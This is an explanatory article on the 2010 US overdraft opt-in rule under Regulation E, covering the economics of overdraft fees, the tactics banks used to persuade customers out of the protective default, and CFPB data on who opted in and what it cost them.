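# Overdraft opt-in rules and how firms persuade users out of protective defaults

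## What is an overdraft, and what did the 2010 rule change?

An overdraft occurs when a bank lets a payment through although the customer's account lacks the money to cover it, leaving a negative balance. Many American banks offer overdraft coverage on their checking accounts. They pay such transactions at their discretion and usually charge a flat fee each time. Since the summer of 2010, a federal opt-in rule has forbidden banks to charge that fee on cash-machine withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases unless the customer has consented beforehand. The rule is part of Regulation E, which governs electronic payments. The Federal Reserve's *Electronic Fund Transfers* (2009) contains the rule's original text and the reasons for it.

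Opting in means giving that consent. A customer who does nothing owes no overdraft fee on these transactions. The rule therefore creates a protective default, a setting that regulators chose to keep users from harm and that applies unless the user acts. Banks could still ask for consent, and overdraft fees were among their largest sources of income from checking accounts.

### How an account goes below zero

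When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's system asks the bank to authorize the amount, and the bank checks it against the money available. The money moves later, at settlement. The account can fall short at either step. Sometimes the balance is already too low when the customer swipes the card, and the bank authorizes the purchase anyway. Sometimes the balance is sufficient at that moment, but a mailed check or an automatic payment, such as a forgotten phone bill, clears before settlement, and the card networks' rules oblige the bank to honor the purchase. The final amount may also be larger than the authorized one. According to the Financial Health Network's *The Ends of the Month*, most card swipes that lead to overdrafts happen while the customer's banking app shows enough money for the purchase.

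Bank managers once decided case by case whether to pay a check that an account could not cover. Cash machine withdrawals and card payments must be approved or refused immediately. According to a white paper by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2013), which now administers Regulation E, banks therefore had to either refuse every electronic payment that exceeded the balance or automate approval. Banks that automated it set an overdraft limit, the amount by which they would let an account go negative, and some considered the customer's deposits, average balance and years with the bank. The FDIC (2008), the federal insurer of bank deposits, surveyed banks about these programs and found a median limit of $500.

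When a bank returns a check unpaid, it usually charges a non-sufficient funds (NSF) fee, commonly the same amount it would have charged for paying the check. The returned payment is called an NSF item. But banks generally charge nothing for declining a debit card at the till, and the customer puts the goods back or pays another way.

### The fee as the price of a loan

*When Nudges Fail* (Willis 2013) describes overdraft coverage as in effect "a low-risk, high-cost loan". The bank advances the missing money, then takes the advance and the fee out of the customer's next deposit before the customer can spend it. Willis adds that banks extend coverage only to customers who make regular deposits, and refuse about a third of the transactions that would overdraw an account. Some customers never repay, but at the large banks that the CFPB studied, the balances written off in 2011 came to only 14.4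 percent of overdraft fees.

If the fee is the price of a loan, it has an annual rate:

annual rate = (fee ÷ amount borrowed) × (365 ÷ days outstanding) × 100

Willis calculates the annual interest rate on an overdraft using the FDIC's medians, a $27 fee and a $20 debit card overdraft, and assumes that the customer repays after seven days. The fee is 1.35 times the loan, and a year has about 52.14 weeks, so the rate is about 7,039 percent. The result depends heavily on the term. The FDIC assumed two weeks and arrived at 3,520 percent. The CFPB later found that customers repaid most overdrafts within three days, and for a three-day loan the same fee works out to about 16,425 percent. Nobody pays these rates for a full year, and the customer in the example pays a $27 fee regardless of the term. The annual rate is useful for comparing overdrafts with the alternatives. Many of the same banks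 offered overdraft lines of credit at around 18 percent, and borrowing $20 for a week at that rate costs about seven cents. Some banks also covered overdrafts with automatic transfers from the customer's savings account. Almost half of the banks that offered these transfers did so for free, and the median fee among the rest was $5.

Customers seldom saw the comparison. Truth-in-lending law, which requires lenders to state their rates, generally does not cover an overdraft if the bank has not agreed in writing to pay it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's January proposal for the rule, also titled *Electronic Fund Transfers* (2009), explains this exception. Competition also did little to lower the price. According to Willis, this is because people who incur overdraft fees do not expect to overdraw, so they do not set up the cheaper arrangements or choose a bank by its overdraft fee.

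### The market before the rule

Overdrafts on debit cards were fairly new when regulators began to address them. The Federal Reserve cites congressional testimony that in 2004 about 80 percent of banks still declined card purchases and cash withdrawals that an account could not cover, without charging a fee. The FDIC's 2007 survey found that 81 percent of banks with automated overdraft programs allowed such transactions.

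Three-quarters of banks (75.1 percent) enrolled customers in these programs automatically. Customers could usually leave if they asked, though some banks gave them no choice. Customers generally had to ask for the cheaper arrangements. For example, 94.7 percent of banks required them to request a link to a savings account. A customer who did nothing therefore ended up with the most expensive option the bank offered. Most banks that covered debit card overdrafts told the customer of the shortfall only after the purchase had gone through. The FDIC's full study (2008) found that only 8.5 percent of banks never disclosed their programs, but these were mostly large banks, and they held 51.7 percent of the money in transaction accounts.

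The order in which a bank processed a day's payments could increase the number of overdraft fees a customer owed. Suppose an account holds $100 and four payments arrive, of $15, $20, $25 and $95. If the bank pays the smallest first, only the $95 payment overdraws the account, and the customer owes one fee. If it pays the largest first, $5 is left and each of the other three payments triggers a fee. More than half of the large banks in the survey processed payments from largest to smallest.

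The FDIC also collected account records from 39 banks, covering about 6.5 million accounts. Willis dates these records to 2006, but each bank supplied data for a twelve-month period between January 2005 and September 2008. The 39 banks were not a random sample, so the figures cannot be generalized to the whole country. The figures count overdrafts and NSF items together.

| Overdrafts and NSF items in 12 months | Share of accounts | Share of fees | Average fees per account |
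|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 75% | none | $0 |
| 1 to 4 | about 12% | about 7% | $64 |
| 5 to 9 | 5.0% | about 9% | $215 |
| 10 to 19 | 4.0% | about 16% | $451 |
| 20 or more | 4.9% | about 68% | $1,610 |

Roughly one account in seven had five or more of these items, and those accounts paid 93.4 percent of the fees. Frequent overdrafters, meaning accounts with more than 10 overdrafts and NSF items in 12 months, are all in the bottom two rows. Because the fees are so concentrated, the number of customers a rule affects can be a poor guide to how much it changes total fees.

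In 2006, these fees earned the banks in the FDIC's survey population an estimated $1.97 billion, or 74 percent of their $2.66 billion in service charges on deposit accounts. The CFPB notes that income from service charges grew over the same decades that banks were dropping monthly account fees. Customers who overdrew their accounts were paying for much of the "free" checking that other customers received.

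It is less certain how poor the paying customers were. Willis cites a consultant's estimate that the poorest tenth of account holders paid 90 percent of overdraft fees. The FDIC's records show a much smaller difference in the same direction. In low-income areas, 7.5 percent of accounts had 20 or more overdrafts and NSF items, compared with 3.8 percent in upper-income areas. Neighborhood income is only a rough measure of a customer's own income, but a twofold difference is hard to reconcile with the consultant's estimate. Younger account holders were also more likely to have such items. Among those aged 18 to 25, 46.4 percent had at least one in the year, compared with 12.2 percent of those over 62.

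### From an opt-out proposal to an opt-in rule

In 2005 the federal banking agencies recommended that banks obtain consent before enrolling customers in overdraft coverage, or at least let them opt out. In May 2008 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed a binding rule that would let customers opt out for every kind of payment, including checks. Banks objected that a customer who opted out might then bounce a check and face a merchant's fee, a bad mark on a credit report or trouble under bad-check laws. Some added that any opt-out right should cover only cash machine and debit card transactions.

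The next proposal was narrower in that way. In January 2009 the Federal Reserve invited comment on two versions. Under the opt-out version, a bank could charge fees until the customer objected, but it had to repeat its notice in every statement period in which it charged one. Under the opt-in version, the bank could not charge fees until the customer agreed, but it did not have to send reminders afterwards. The Federal Reserve received more than 20,700 letters, about 16,000 of them form letters. Consumer groups, members of Congress, other regulators and nearly all the individuals who wrote about the choice favored opt-in, while most of the industry favored opt-out. A majority of consumers interviewed also preferred an opt-in rule, even if they themselves would choose to have card overdrafts paid. On November 12, 2009, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that it had adopted the opt-in version.

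### What the rule requires

The rule restricts overdraft fees but not overdrafts themselves. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.17 Requirements for Overdraft Services*, a bank may cover a debit card purchase for a customer who has not opted in, as long as it charges nothing for doing so, and opting in does not entitle a customer to have any particular purchase paid.

The rule covers transactions at cash machines and one-time debit card purchases, whether in a shop, online or by telephone. It doesn't cover checks, recurring card payments or transfers through the automated clearinghouse, the network that moves money directly between bank accounts. The Federal Reserve excluded these for two reasons. First, people told its interviewers that they used checks and recurring payments for rent, utilities and other important bills, and wanted those paid. Second, returning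 a check cost the customer more than covering it, while declining a card cost nothing. Banks charged about $26 whether they covered a check or returned it. In one survey, merchants charged an average of $25 for a returned check, so a covered rent check cost the customer about $26 and a bounced one about $51. In the FDIC's account records, debit card purchases and cash machine transactions produced 48.8 percent of all overdrafts and NSF items, so the rule applied to about half of the activity.

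As of 2026, the eCFR's *Requirements for overdraft services* still requires a bank to complete several steps before it charges a fee on a covered transaction. The bank must give the customer a notice, separate from all other information and similar to a model form, that describes the service and states the fees, any daily limit on them, and whether the bank offers a line of credit or a linked account. The customer must then consent affirmatively, and separately from any other consent. A pre-ticked box does not count, nor does a sentence in the contract that everyone signs to open an account. A bank may require a new customer to choose before it opens the account, but if the customer marks nothing, the bank must treat that as a refusal. After the customer agrees, the bank must confirm the consent in writing, or electronically if the customer accepts that, and state that the customer may revoke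 it.

Consent lasts until the customer revokes it, and the customer can do so at any time by the same means the bank provides for consenting. Consumer advocates had asked for periodic statements to include a reminder of this right, but the Federal Reserve thought it unnecessary for people who had chosen the service. On a joint account, one holder's consent binds the other.

The rule protects customers from pressure to opt in mainly by requiring equal treatment. A bank must give customers who don't opt in the same interest rates, account fees, minimum balances, type of card and online services as those who do. It also may not refuse to cover checks because a customer hasn't agreed to coverage of card purchases. The Federal Reserve feared that a bank might otherwise offer free accounts to customers who opted in and charge everyone else a monthly fee. Many people would choose the free account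 because they optimistically assumed they would never overdraw, and some would end up paying far more in overdraft fees than they would have paid in monthly fees.

Banks needed consent before charging any such fee on accounts opened on or after July 1, 2010. The requirement took effect for older accounts on August 15, 2010.

### Why opt-in, and what the banks said against it

The choice between the two versions depended on what happens to people who do nothing. More people end up with an option when it applies automatically than when they have to choose it, which is called the default effect. The Federal Reserve took its evidence from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts into which American employees pay part of their wages. It cited two studies, one by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea and one by Gabriel Carroll, James Choi and colleagues, which found that many more employees took part when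 employers enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Willis cites another study in which over 85 percent of new hires participated under automatic enrollment, nearly double the earlier rate.

The same reasoning suggested that inertia would leave people paying for overdraft coverage they did not want under an opt-out rule, but would protect them under an opt-in rule. This assumes that inertia is as strong at a bank as in a workplace retirement plan. Studies of retirement plans could not test that assumption, because employers had no wish to talk anyone out of the default.

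The Federal Reserve had other reasons for the rule. The fee for overdrawing on a small card purchase was often larger than the purchase, and fees could reach hundreds of dollars in a day. People who frequently overdrew might struggle to repay both the fees and the shortfall, and so overdraw again. An opt-in rule seemed the best way to keep them out of that cycle. Many customers also did not know they could overdraw with a card. In a Consumers Union poll, 48 percent wrongly thought a cash machine would decline a withdrawal larger than their balance.

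The evidence on what customers wanted was mixed. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, asked people about a $5 purchase that would bring a $34 fee, and 80 percent wanted the purchase declined. The American Bankers Association asked people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, and 96 percent said they had wanted the payment covered. Both results can be true, since the first group was asked about a small purchase with a large fee, and the second had recently needed the money. The Federal Reserve asked about different kinds of payment separately in its own interviews, so they are a better guide to which payments should require opt-in, though interviews with a few groups of consumers are weak evidence of how millions would choose.

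Banks objected that most debit card purchases authorized against an insufficient balance later settled without a fee because a deposit arrived in time, so an opt-in rule would make them decline purchases that would not have led to a fee. The Federal Reserve conceded that some such purchases would be declined, but replied that the number was hard to estimate, that banks had their own reasons to avoid declining customers, and that customers unhappy about a first refusal could then opt in. Banks also warned that losing fee revenue would end free accounts. The Federal Reserve answered that some customers might pay more up front, but that clearer prices and the chance to avoid overdraft fees were worth it.

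Other complaints concerned cost and disruption. Many banks said their computers could cover all types of payment or none, and could not distinguish a one-time card purchase from a recurring one. The Federal Reserve kept the distinction but allowed banks to rely on the codes that merchants attach to each transaction. Banks also wanted existing customers to keep their coverage unless they opted out. The Federal Reserve instead applied the opt-in rule to everyone. By one estimate, only about 14 percent of customers left their bank in a given year, so a rule for new accounts alone would have missed most people for years.

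Consumer groups and the Federal Reserve both expected banks to encourage customers to opt in. The groups warned that banks might steer new customers toward that choice. The Federal Reserve had considered making banks provide a toll-free number for customers who wanted to opt out and a direct web address for the consent form. It dropped both requirements from the final rule, reasoning that banks now had an incentive to make opting in easy.

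## How did banks persuade customers to opt in?

The opt-in rule protected customers who did nothing, so a bank that wanted their consent had to get them to act. Willis describes three groups of forces that normally keep people in a default. First, leaving may take effort, or people may not know how to leave or that they can. Second, biases such as the fear of loss lead people to favor what they already have. Third, people treat a default as advice or come to like it through experience. Willis cites a survey that asked employees why they had stayed in a default retirement plan, and some gave more than one reason. Of those surveyed, 37.9 percent had never got around to choosing, 28.4 percent lacked information about their options, 20 percent believed their employer endorsed the default, and 19 percent did not know they could leave.

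Defaults have little effect without these forces. In an experiment by Julie Agnew and colleagues (2008), people chose between two options, one marked as the default. Switching was free and obvious, everyone had to decide during the session, and nobody had reason to take the label as advice. The label had little or no effect on what they chose. Willis argues that banks created similar conditions for overdraft coverage, and often made the forces favor opting in.

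Willis's evidence comes from banks' leaflets and websites, from press reports, and from customers and employees who complained to consumer websites. It shows that some banks used each method, but not how many did or how many consents each method produced. Willis uses "bank" for any institution that offers checking accounts, and several of the examples come from credit unions, which their customers own.

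### Making it easy to say yes

Changing a setting usually takes a little effort, which people won't make if they expect no benefit. Banks made opting in almost effortless. They mailed existing customers stamped, addressed cards with a box to tick. They also let customers consent by pressing a button on a cash machine, and stationed employees beside the machines to recommend overdraft coverage to people withdrawing money.

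Banks made more effort to persuade customers who frequently overdrew, phoning them at home or approaching them when they came into a branch on other business. These customers had paid most of the fees before the rule, so consent from one of them was worth far more than consent from someone who never overdrew. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Groups' Comments to the CPFB* (2012), a joint submission with two other groups, quotes consultants who told banks to call any customer "in the top 29% of abusers" and to offer gifts and cash, because "this is your most profitable fee group".

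Banks could make opting in as easy as declining for new customers by requiring a choice at account opening. Customers ticked one box on the form whether they accepted or declined. Some existing customers who logged in to online banking also had to click a button to accept or refuse before they could reach their accounts.

A web page that will not advance until the customer picks an option presents a forced choice. Inaction still formally counts as a refusal, but the customer cannot get past the page by doing nothing. Willis suggests that forced choice may explain why new customers appear to have opted in at higher rates than existing ones.

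### Making it tiresome to say no

Banks repeatedly asked customers who had not opted in to do so. They made offers by mail and email, on cash machines, in online banking and through tellers. The offers stopped when a customer opted in, but not when a customer ticked the box to refuse. The Center for Responsible Lending described one bank that repeated the pitch whenever customers who had not opted in called about something else. The rule required banks to give customers who declined the same account terms, but it did not limit how often banks could ask.

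In April 2011, the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against overdraft fees, published a survey of bank customers. Its *Banks Collect Overdraft Opt-ins Through Misleading Marketing* (2011) reports that almost half of those who had opted in did so at least partly to stop their banks' messages about it. CBS News' *Scared Stupid* gives the sample as 916 adults who actively used their checking accounts, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Studies say bank customers still confused by debit-card overdraft policies* (2011) describes the survey as random. Only a third of the respondents, about 300 people, had opted in, so sampling error alone could shift the "almost half" figure by five or six percentage points either way.

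Interviewers read out nine possible reasons for opting in and asked how important each had been. People often agree with suggested reasons they would not have mentioned themselves. So although the solicitations played some part for almost half of those who opted in, probably far fewer would have declined without them.

Some banks also offered customers a benefit for opting in. SharePlus Federal Bank told customers in a flyer that with coverage they could use their cards before a deposit became available, and had until the end of the business day to put the money in. Customers who declined might "need to make deposits well in advance". Because a deposited check can take up to eleven days to clear, the offer could matter a great deal to someone with little in the account. Willis regards it as a clear violation of the equal-terms requirement. A bank could answer that the flyer was only describing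 overdraft coverage, which approves purchases before the money arrives.

### Coverage as something to keep

People generally give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, and they value a thing more once they have it. These tendencies favor whichever option people see as their starting point. The opt-in rule was supposed to make that starting point an account without fee-based card coverage. But in early 2010, existing customers at most banks already had the coverage because the banks had enrolled them automatically.

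At the industry's request, the Federal Reserve allowed banks to collect consent before the rule took effect. Banks could therefore ask customers to keep a service they already had. Lapeer County Bank & Trust headed its appeal "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection", and SharePlus wrote "STAY PROTECTED". One bank employee told a journalist that nearly every customer would agree to opt in if told that doing so kept the account exactly as it was, because "people are scared of change".

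The description was accurate for these customers, who would lose card coverage if they did not respond, but misleading for anyone who opened an account later. Yet nearly three years after the start date, one bank's website still described the coverage as a feature of the customer's checking account and added that there was "no fee to keep the coverage".

A bank could just as accurately have described opting in as losing a protection. One wording that the CFPB (2015) drafted to test for a new consent form presented the default as "spending controls" that came with the account and protected customers from spending more than they had. Customers who ticked the box would be turning those controls off.

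The order of the options may also have mattered. According to query theory, a psychological explanation of loss aversion, people consider options one at a time and think of more points in favor of the first. Banks described the benefits of coverage before they mentioned the default, and their consent forms put "Yes" above "No", reversing the order on the official model form. First Horizon Bank's *Overdraft Authorization Manual Form*, dated September 2024, still lists opting in first. Willis does not estimate how many customers the order alone persuaded, and it probably had little influence compared with the phone calls and login screens.

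### Free today, a fee later

People tend to give less weight to costs and benefits that are distant or uncertain. This is one reason many employees never sign up for a retirement plan, since saving reduces this month's pay in return for an uncertain sum decades away. The same tendency favored opting in to overdraft coverage. Customers got peace of mind at once and paid nothing until they overdrew, which most of them did not expect to do.

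Capital One told customers on its website that "opting in is free and easy". Giving consent was free, but using the coverage cost money. A TD Bank customer reported that a caller had described the coverage itself as free and had mentioned fees only to say that they "would stay the same". Susan Weinstock, who directed research on checking accounts at the nonprofit Pew, said after focus groups that many people thought the bank's "protection" meant they would not pay an overdraft fee at all.

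Banks also made the benefit of overdraft coverage sound certain. Their examples included car repairs on a trip and a gas station where the customer might otherwise be stranded. A letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2010) to a federal bank regulator describes a page on TD Bank's website about a customer named Molly who needed asthma medicine. But coverage did not guarantee that Molly could buy it, because banks still refused many overdrafts.

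The fee came later and often surprised customers. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Overdrawn* (2014), 84 percent of people who had paid a debit card overdraft fee in 2013 said their bank had not warned them before the transaction, and 26 percent learned of the overdraft five or more days afterwards. In Pew's 2012 survey, 90 percent of such customers said they had overdrawn by mistake.

Customers who regretted opting in could revoke consent at any time, but that meant making an effort now to avoid fees they still did not expect to incur. Inertia, which had kept customers out of overdraft coverage, now helped keep them in it. In the 2013 survey, 19 percent of those who had paid a fee said they had responded to overdraft fees by dropping the coverage, and 28 percent by closing an account.

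### Deadlines, advice and sales staff

Procrastination was the most common reason in the retirement survey. Before August 2010, banks countered it by presenting the rule's start date as the last chance to respond, although customers could opt in at any later time, even at the moment they needed the money. Public Service Credit Union headed a letter to its members "Urgent notice" and told them "Your signature is required." Another institution asked customers to reply "to avoid any interruptions in how we service your account". The gifts and cash that consultants recommended would also have discouraged delay, though Willis says only that some banks may have offered them.

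Such letters probably also changed how customers thought about blame. People usually blame themselves more when harm follows from something they did than when it follows from doing nothing. This tendency, which psychologists call omission bias, normally favors keeping a default. It leads some parents to refuse a vaccine even though they know the disease is the greater risk. But a customer who believes the bank requires an answer may see not replying as a decision too, and expect to regret it if their card is declined at a checkout.

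People can also interpret a default as advice. Customers might have inferred from the opt-in rule that the Federal Reserve thought most people were better off without fee-based card coverage. Banks gave them the opposite advice. ABCO Federal Credit Union and Athol Credit Union used the same sentence: "The majority of our members prefer having this service." That claim is hard to reconcile with the Center for Responsible Lending's survey, in which only a third of account holders had opted in, though it may have been true of a particular credit union.

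One bank obscured which option was the default. On its form, it told customers that opting in took effect immediately but that a refusal could take until the second business day. In a flyer, it wrote that customers who did not want coverage could ask a banker to "remove this service". Anyone reading these documents would reasonably conclude that the account came with card overdraft coverage.

Customers also had little chance to experience the default before deciding. People often come to prefer a setting after using it for a while. Banks pressed existing customers to decide before the rule took effect and new customers to decide on the day they opened the account. These customers might never have had a card declined at no charge, or discovered that they could postpone the purchase or pay for it more cheaply.

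Banks did much of the persuading in conversation, where customers had less chance to read the terms. At least one institution offered employees a bonus for persuading customers with a history of overdrafts to opt in. Employees elsewhere said their employers made them use deceptive tactics to sell coverage. A customer who called her bank about something else reported that the representative offered to "do me the favor of adding overdraft protection" and never asked whether she wanted it. Such complaints alone show only that some people had these experiences, but regulators later brought cases against banks over similar conduct.

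### How the official form helped

The Federal Reserve required a separate notice so that banks could not bury consent in the fine print. But the notice also helped the banks. Some people stay in a default because they do not know they have a choice, and every customer a bank wanted to charge would now receive a page about that choice. Banks could not add a sales pitch to the notice, but they could make one in separate documents.

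The model for this notice, Form A-9, explains what an overdraft is, which overdrafts the bank covers and what they cost. The customer can tear off and return the bottom section, which has one box for refusing card coverage and another for accepting it. Willis objects that two boxes imply that the customer must tick one. A customer who left both blank or threw the form away stayed in the default, as did one who ticked the refusal box. The CFPB's commentary makes the refusal box optional, so a bank could have provided only a box for consent.

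Willis also objects that the choice does not show which option is the default. This is fair as a criticism of the boxes but too harsh on the form as a whole, because a careful reader could work out the default from text higher up the page. There, the final version, *A-9 Model Consent Form for Overdraft Services* (2010), states that the bank does not pay overdrafts on cash-machine and everyday card transactions "unless you ask us to (see below)". An earlier draft, *A-9 Model Consent Form for Overdraft Services* (2008), was plainer, stating in its first sentence that the bank would not pay these overdrafts "unless you tell us you want overdraft coverage". The final form begins by defining an overdraft instead.

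The vocabulary also made the choice harder to understand. Form A-9 uses "standard overdraft practices" for the treatment that comes with every account, then uses the same phrase to introduce the fees, including those for card overdrafts. Readers could easily conclude that card coverage was standard. Comerica's *Consent Form for Overdraft Services* calls the optional coverage an "enhanced overdraft service", which makes the default sound inferior. Other institutions sold it as "Courtesy Pay", "Bounce Protection" or "Overdraft Privilege", so customers comparing banks first had to recognize that these were the same thing.

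The Federal Reserve had tried to make the notice clear. Its contractor, ICF Macro (2009), tested revised versions in four rounds of consumer interviews between May and September 2009. These interviews could show whether people understood the notice when they sat down to read it, but banks had not yet begun their campaigns, so the interviews could not show how people would respond to it after weeks of letters and phone calls.

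One of the wordings the CFPB tested in 2015 has a single box beside a statement that the bank will decline these transactions without a fee if the customer leaves the box blank. After interviewing more than 80 people, the CFPB published four prototypes of a new form and asked the public for comments.

### What customers thought they had agreed to

Many people who opted in misunderstood what they would get. In the Center for Responsible Lending's survey, 64 percent of those who opted in said an important reason was to keep paper checks from bouncing, although the opt-in rule does not apply to checks. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for a declined debit card purchase, but banks charged no such fee.

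Both mistakes are easy to make because banks often called debit cards "check cards", returned checks do cost money, and some prepaid cards carry a fee for declined purchases. Overdraft terms also involve several kinds of fees and payments, which makes them harder to understand for the 22 percent of American adults who, the Consumer Federation of America and its partners note, have less than basic ability with numbers.

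Banks' advertising encouraged the confusion. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Survey finds low opt-in rate, high number of misperceptions* quotes a bank that urged customers to opt in and "save money by avoiding retailers' returned check fees". Another bank promised to protect customers from "the cost and embarrassment of having your transactions denied".

The American Bankers Association rejected the survey. Its spokeswoman, Nessa Feddis, told CBS News that interviewers had offered people "confusing, trick answers". The criticism is partly fair, because one suggested reason for opting in was that customers without coverage would pay a fee for declined card purchases, and some respondents may have learned of this nonexistent fee from the interviewer. However, the interviewers warned that some of the statements might not be true of the respondent's bank, and respondents could say that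 a reason had not been a factor. The results are therefore good evidence that many customers did not understand what the rule covered, but weaker evidence that these beliefs caused people to opt in.

The Center for Responsible Lending similarly complained that the question in the bankers' own survey left out the difference in cost between a returned check and a declined card purchase.

*Overdraft America* (Pew Center on the States, 2012) reports a survey on whether customers knew they had opted in. Social Science Research Solutions screened a nationally representative sample of 6,043 adults in March and April 2012 and interviewed 606 who had paid an overdraft penalty fee on a debit card transaction in the past year. Banks may charge this fee only with consent, so all of these people should have opted in. When asked whether, as far as they knew, they had chosen to sign up for coverage that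 charges a fee for each overdraft, 54 percent said no, 37 percent said yes and 8 percent did not know. The margin of error was about four percentage points.

The same firm asked 671 people this question in late 2013. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported that 52 percent did not believe they had opted in and 41 percent recalled doing so. The similarity to the earlier result makes a chance finding unlikely, but both surveys relied on self-reports and neither checked them against bank records.

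Willis argues that the survey answers are unlikely to understate how many people opted in, because anyone who wanted to give a respectable answer would have said yes. Banks had told customers that they should opt in, and hardly anyone in the media argued against it. But the answers could be wrong for other reasons. People who have just paid a $35 fee may prefer to think that they never agreed to it. Others may have ticked a box two years earlier and forgotten. On a joint account, a spouse may have consented for both. Some respondents may have confused a one-time purchase with a recurring card payment, for which the bank needed no consent.

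The surveys cannot distinguish these people from customers who consented without understanding, or from customers whom a bank enrolled without consent. But even the most innocent explanation is a problem for the rule, because many customers who were paying for coverage did not know they had chosen it and so had no reason to think of revoking their consent.

### Banks that gave up the fee

Some banks did not campaign to get customers to opt in. According to the Consumer Federation of America and its partners, Citibank had never charged overdraft fees on debit card purchases or cash-machine withdrawals, and HSBC stopped charging them. Bank of America, the largest issuer of debit cards, ended the fee on card purchases in 2010. A Bank of America executive said customers kept telling the bank "just don't let me spend money that I don't have". The bank found that complaints fell sharply and satisfaction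 rose after the change.

In mid-2012 the other nine of the country's twelve largest banks still charged the fee on card purchases. The federation also surveyed banks with branches on military bases that year and found that at least 90 percent asked customers to opt in, though a bank can ask without using the pressure that Willis describes. The consumer groups worried that the banks that had given up the fee would bring it back, because investors had a reason to press for it as long as competitors collected it.

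## Who opted in, and what did it cost them?

The CFPB studied account records from a group of large banks that it supervises, and published its findings in 2013, 2014 and 2017. The customers who had overdrawn most were the most likely to opt in, but most of them had not opted in. Customers who opted in paid much more in fees than those who didn't, partly because they overdrew more anyway.

### The records

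The 2013 study, a CFPB white paper, describes how overdraft programs work. The banks calculated many of its figures themselves, for 2010 and 2011, and did not all count overdrafts the same way. But its data begin before the rule took effect, so it can relate customers' opt-in choices to their earlier overdrafts.

A year later, *Data Point*, by Bakker, Kelly and colleagues at the CFPB (2014), used data on individual transactions instead. It covers about two million accounts from January 2011 to June 2012 and includes only active accounts, where the customer made more than one payment or withdrawal a month on average.

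In *Data Point*, a later paper in the same series, Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017) added credit records to a sample of about 240,000 of these active accounts. They oversampled frequent overdrafters, who held about 48,000 of the sampled accounts, and weighted the results to correct for this. They counted overdrafts and NSF items from July 2011 to June 2012 and left accounts with less than six months of data out of the main analysis.

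The three studies use overlapping groups of banks and similar periods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate samples would give. The banks each had more than $10 billion in assets, and the CFPB did not consider them representative of the whole market. The CFPB's *Data Point* on smaller institutions covers 3,904 banks and credit unions, mostly in 2014. Those with overdraft programs earned about as much overdraft revenue per account as the large banks did. This suggests that overdrafts cost customers similar amounts at smaller institutions, but it is not evidence that the same kinds of customers opted in.

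The studies also count accounts rather than people. Low and colleagues calculate from a Federal Reserve survey that only about one in three checking accounts in 2010 was the sole one in its household. A bank's record of consent also does not prove that the customer chose deliberately, since many of the fee payers surveyed by the Pew Charitable Trusts did not believe they had opted in.

### Opt-in rates by overdraft history

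For the 2013 study, the CFPB sorted accounts by their number of overdrafts and NSF items in the first half of 2010, then checked which had opted in by the end of that year. Overall, 15.2 percent had. The rate was 11.3 percent among accounts with no overdrafts or NSF items in those six months and 44.7 percent among accounts with more than 10, so most accounts stayed in the default even in the heaviest group.

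Customers who overdrew often may have had more reason to want their card payments approved, but banks also tried hardest to persuade them. The CFPB mentioned both explanations and did not try to separate them.

Low and colleagues found a similar pattern over a full year. Among frequent overdrafters, 30.5 percent had opted in, compared with 12.2 percent of other accounts. The opt-in rate for frequent overdrafters is lower than the rate for the heaviest group in the 2013 study, partly because more accounts pass a threshold of 10 in a year than in six months. Frequent overdrafters made up 9.1 percent of accounts in Low and colleagues' data, while the heaviest group made up 3.1 percent in the 2013 study.

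The 2017 figures also mostly cover overdrafts that happened after customers had chosen whether to opt in. Opting in can turn an occasional overdrafter into a frequent one, because the bank then approves purchases it would otherwise have declined. The 2013 figures are therefore better evidence of who chose coverage.

Among frequent overdrafters, the opt-in rate varied only modestly with financial circumstances. Low and colleagues used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases, to sort those with credit scores into five groups. People without scores formed a sixth. Opt-in rates ranged from 24.5 to 37.9 percent across the six groups. The rate was highest in a group whose typical account had 43 overdrafts and NSF items a year. But the group with by far the largest deposits, a median of $7,828 a month, had the next highest rate, 32.8 percent. People without credit scores had the smallest deposits,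 a median of $1,313, and the lowest opt-in rate, 24.5 percent.

### Most consents came from people who rarely overdrew

Although heavy users opted in at the highest rate, they gave only a small share of the consents because there were so few of them. The 2013 study reports how large each group was and how often its members opted in, which is enough to calculate who made up the opted-in accounts:

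share of opted-in accounts = (group's share of all accounts × group's opt-in rate) ÷ overall opt-in rate

| Overdrafts and NSF items, January to June 2010 | Share of all accounts | Opt-in rate by December 2010 | Opted-in accounts per 1,000 accounts | Share of opted-in accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | 92 | 60% |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | 28 | 18% |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | 19 | 13% |
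| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | 14 | 9% |

Out of every 1,000 accounts, about 153 had opted in. About 92 of these had no overdraft or NSF item in the first half of 2010, and only 14 had more than 10.

Heavy users make up a larger share when the count covers a full year. The same calculation with the 2017 figures shows that frequent overdrafters held about 20 percent of opted-in accounts. Bakker and colleagues, who counted overdrafts but not NSF items, found that 17.8 percent of opted-in accounts had more than 10 overdrafts in a year and 54.4 percent had none.

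The 60 percent figure probably overstates the share of opted-in customers who had not recently overdrawn, because the 2013 study includes accounts their owners hardly used. American Banker's *Consumers Avoiding Overdraft Coverage* describes a telephone survey of 1,014 adults in autumn 2010, in which 22 percent said they had opted in. Of these, 55 percent had overdrawn in the previous six months, leaving 45 percent who had not. This is a rough estimate, because only about 220 respondents had opted in and they answered from memory. But like the 2013 study, it suggests that many people who opted in had shown no recent need for coverage.

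Opting in cost many people nothing, at least in the short run. In the 2014 study, 17.8 percent of opted-in accounts had more than 10 overdrafts a year, and these accounts incurred 84.3 percent of all overdraft fees on opted-in accounts.

### Differences between banks

Opt-in rates varied about as much by bank as by customers' overdraft history. Among accounts with more than 10 overdrafts and NSF items in six months, an average of 65.6 percent opted in at the two banks in the 2013 study with the highest rates for this group, compared with 16.2 percent at the two with the lowest. That is about a fourfold difference, similar to the one between heavy users and customers with no overdrafts across all the banks.

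At the two banks with high opt-in rates, 20.3 percent of customers with 10 or fewer overdrafts and NSF items opted in, a higher share than among the heaviest users at the two banks with low rates.

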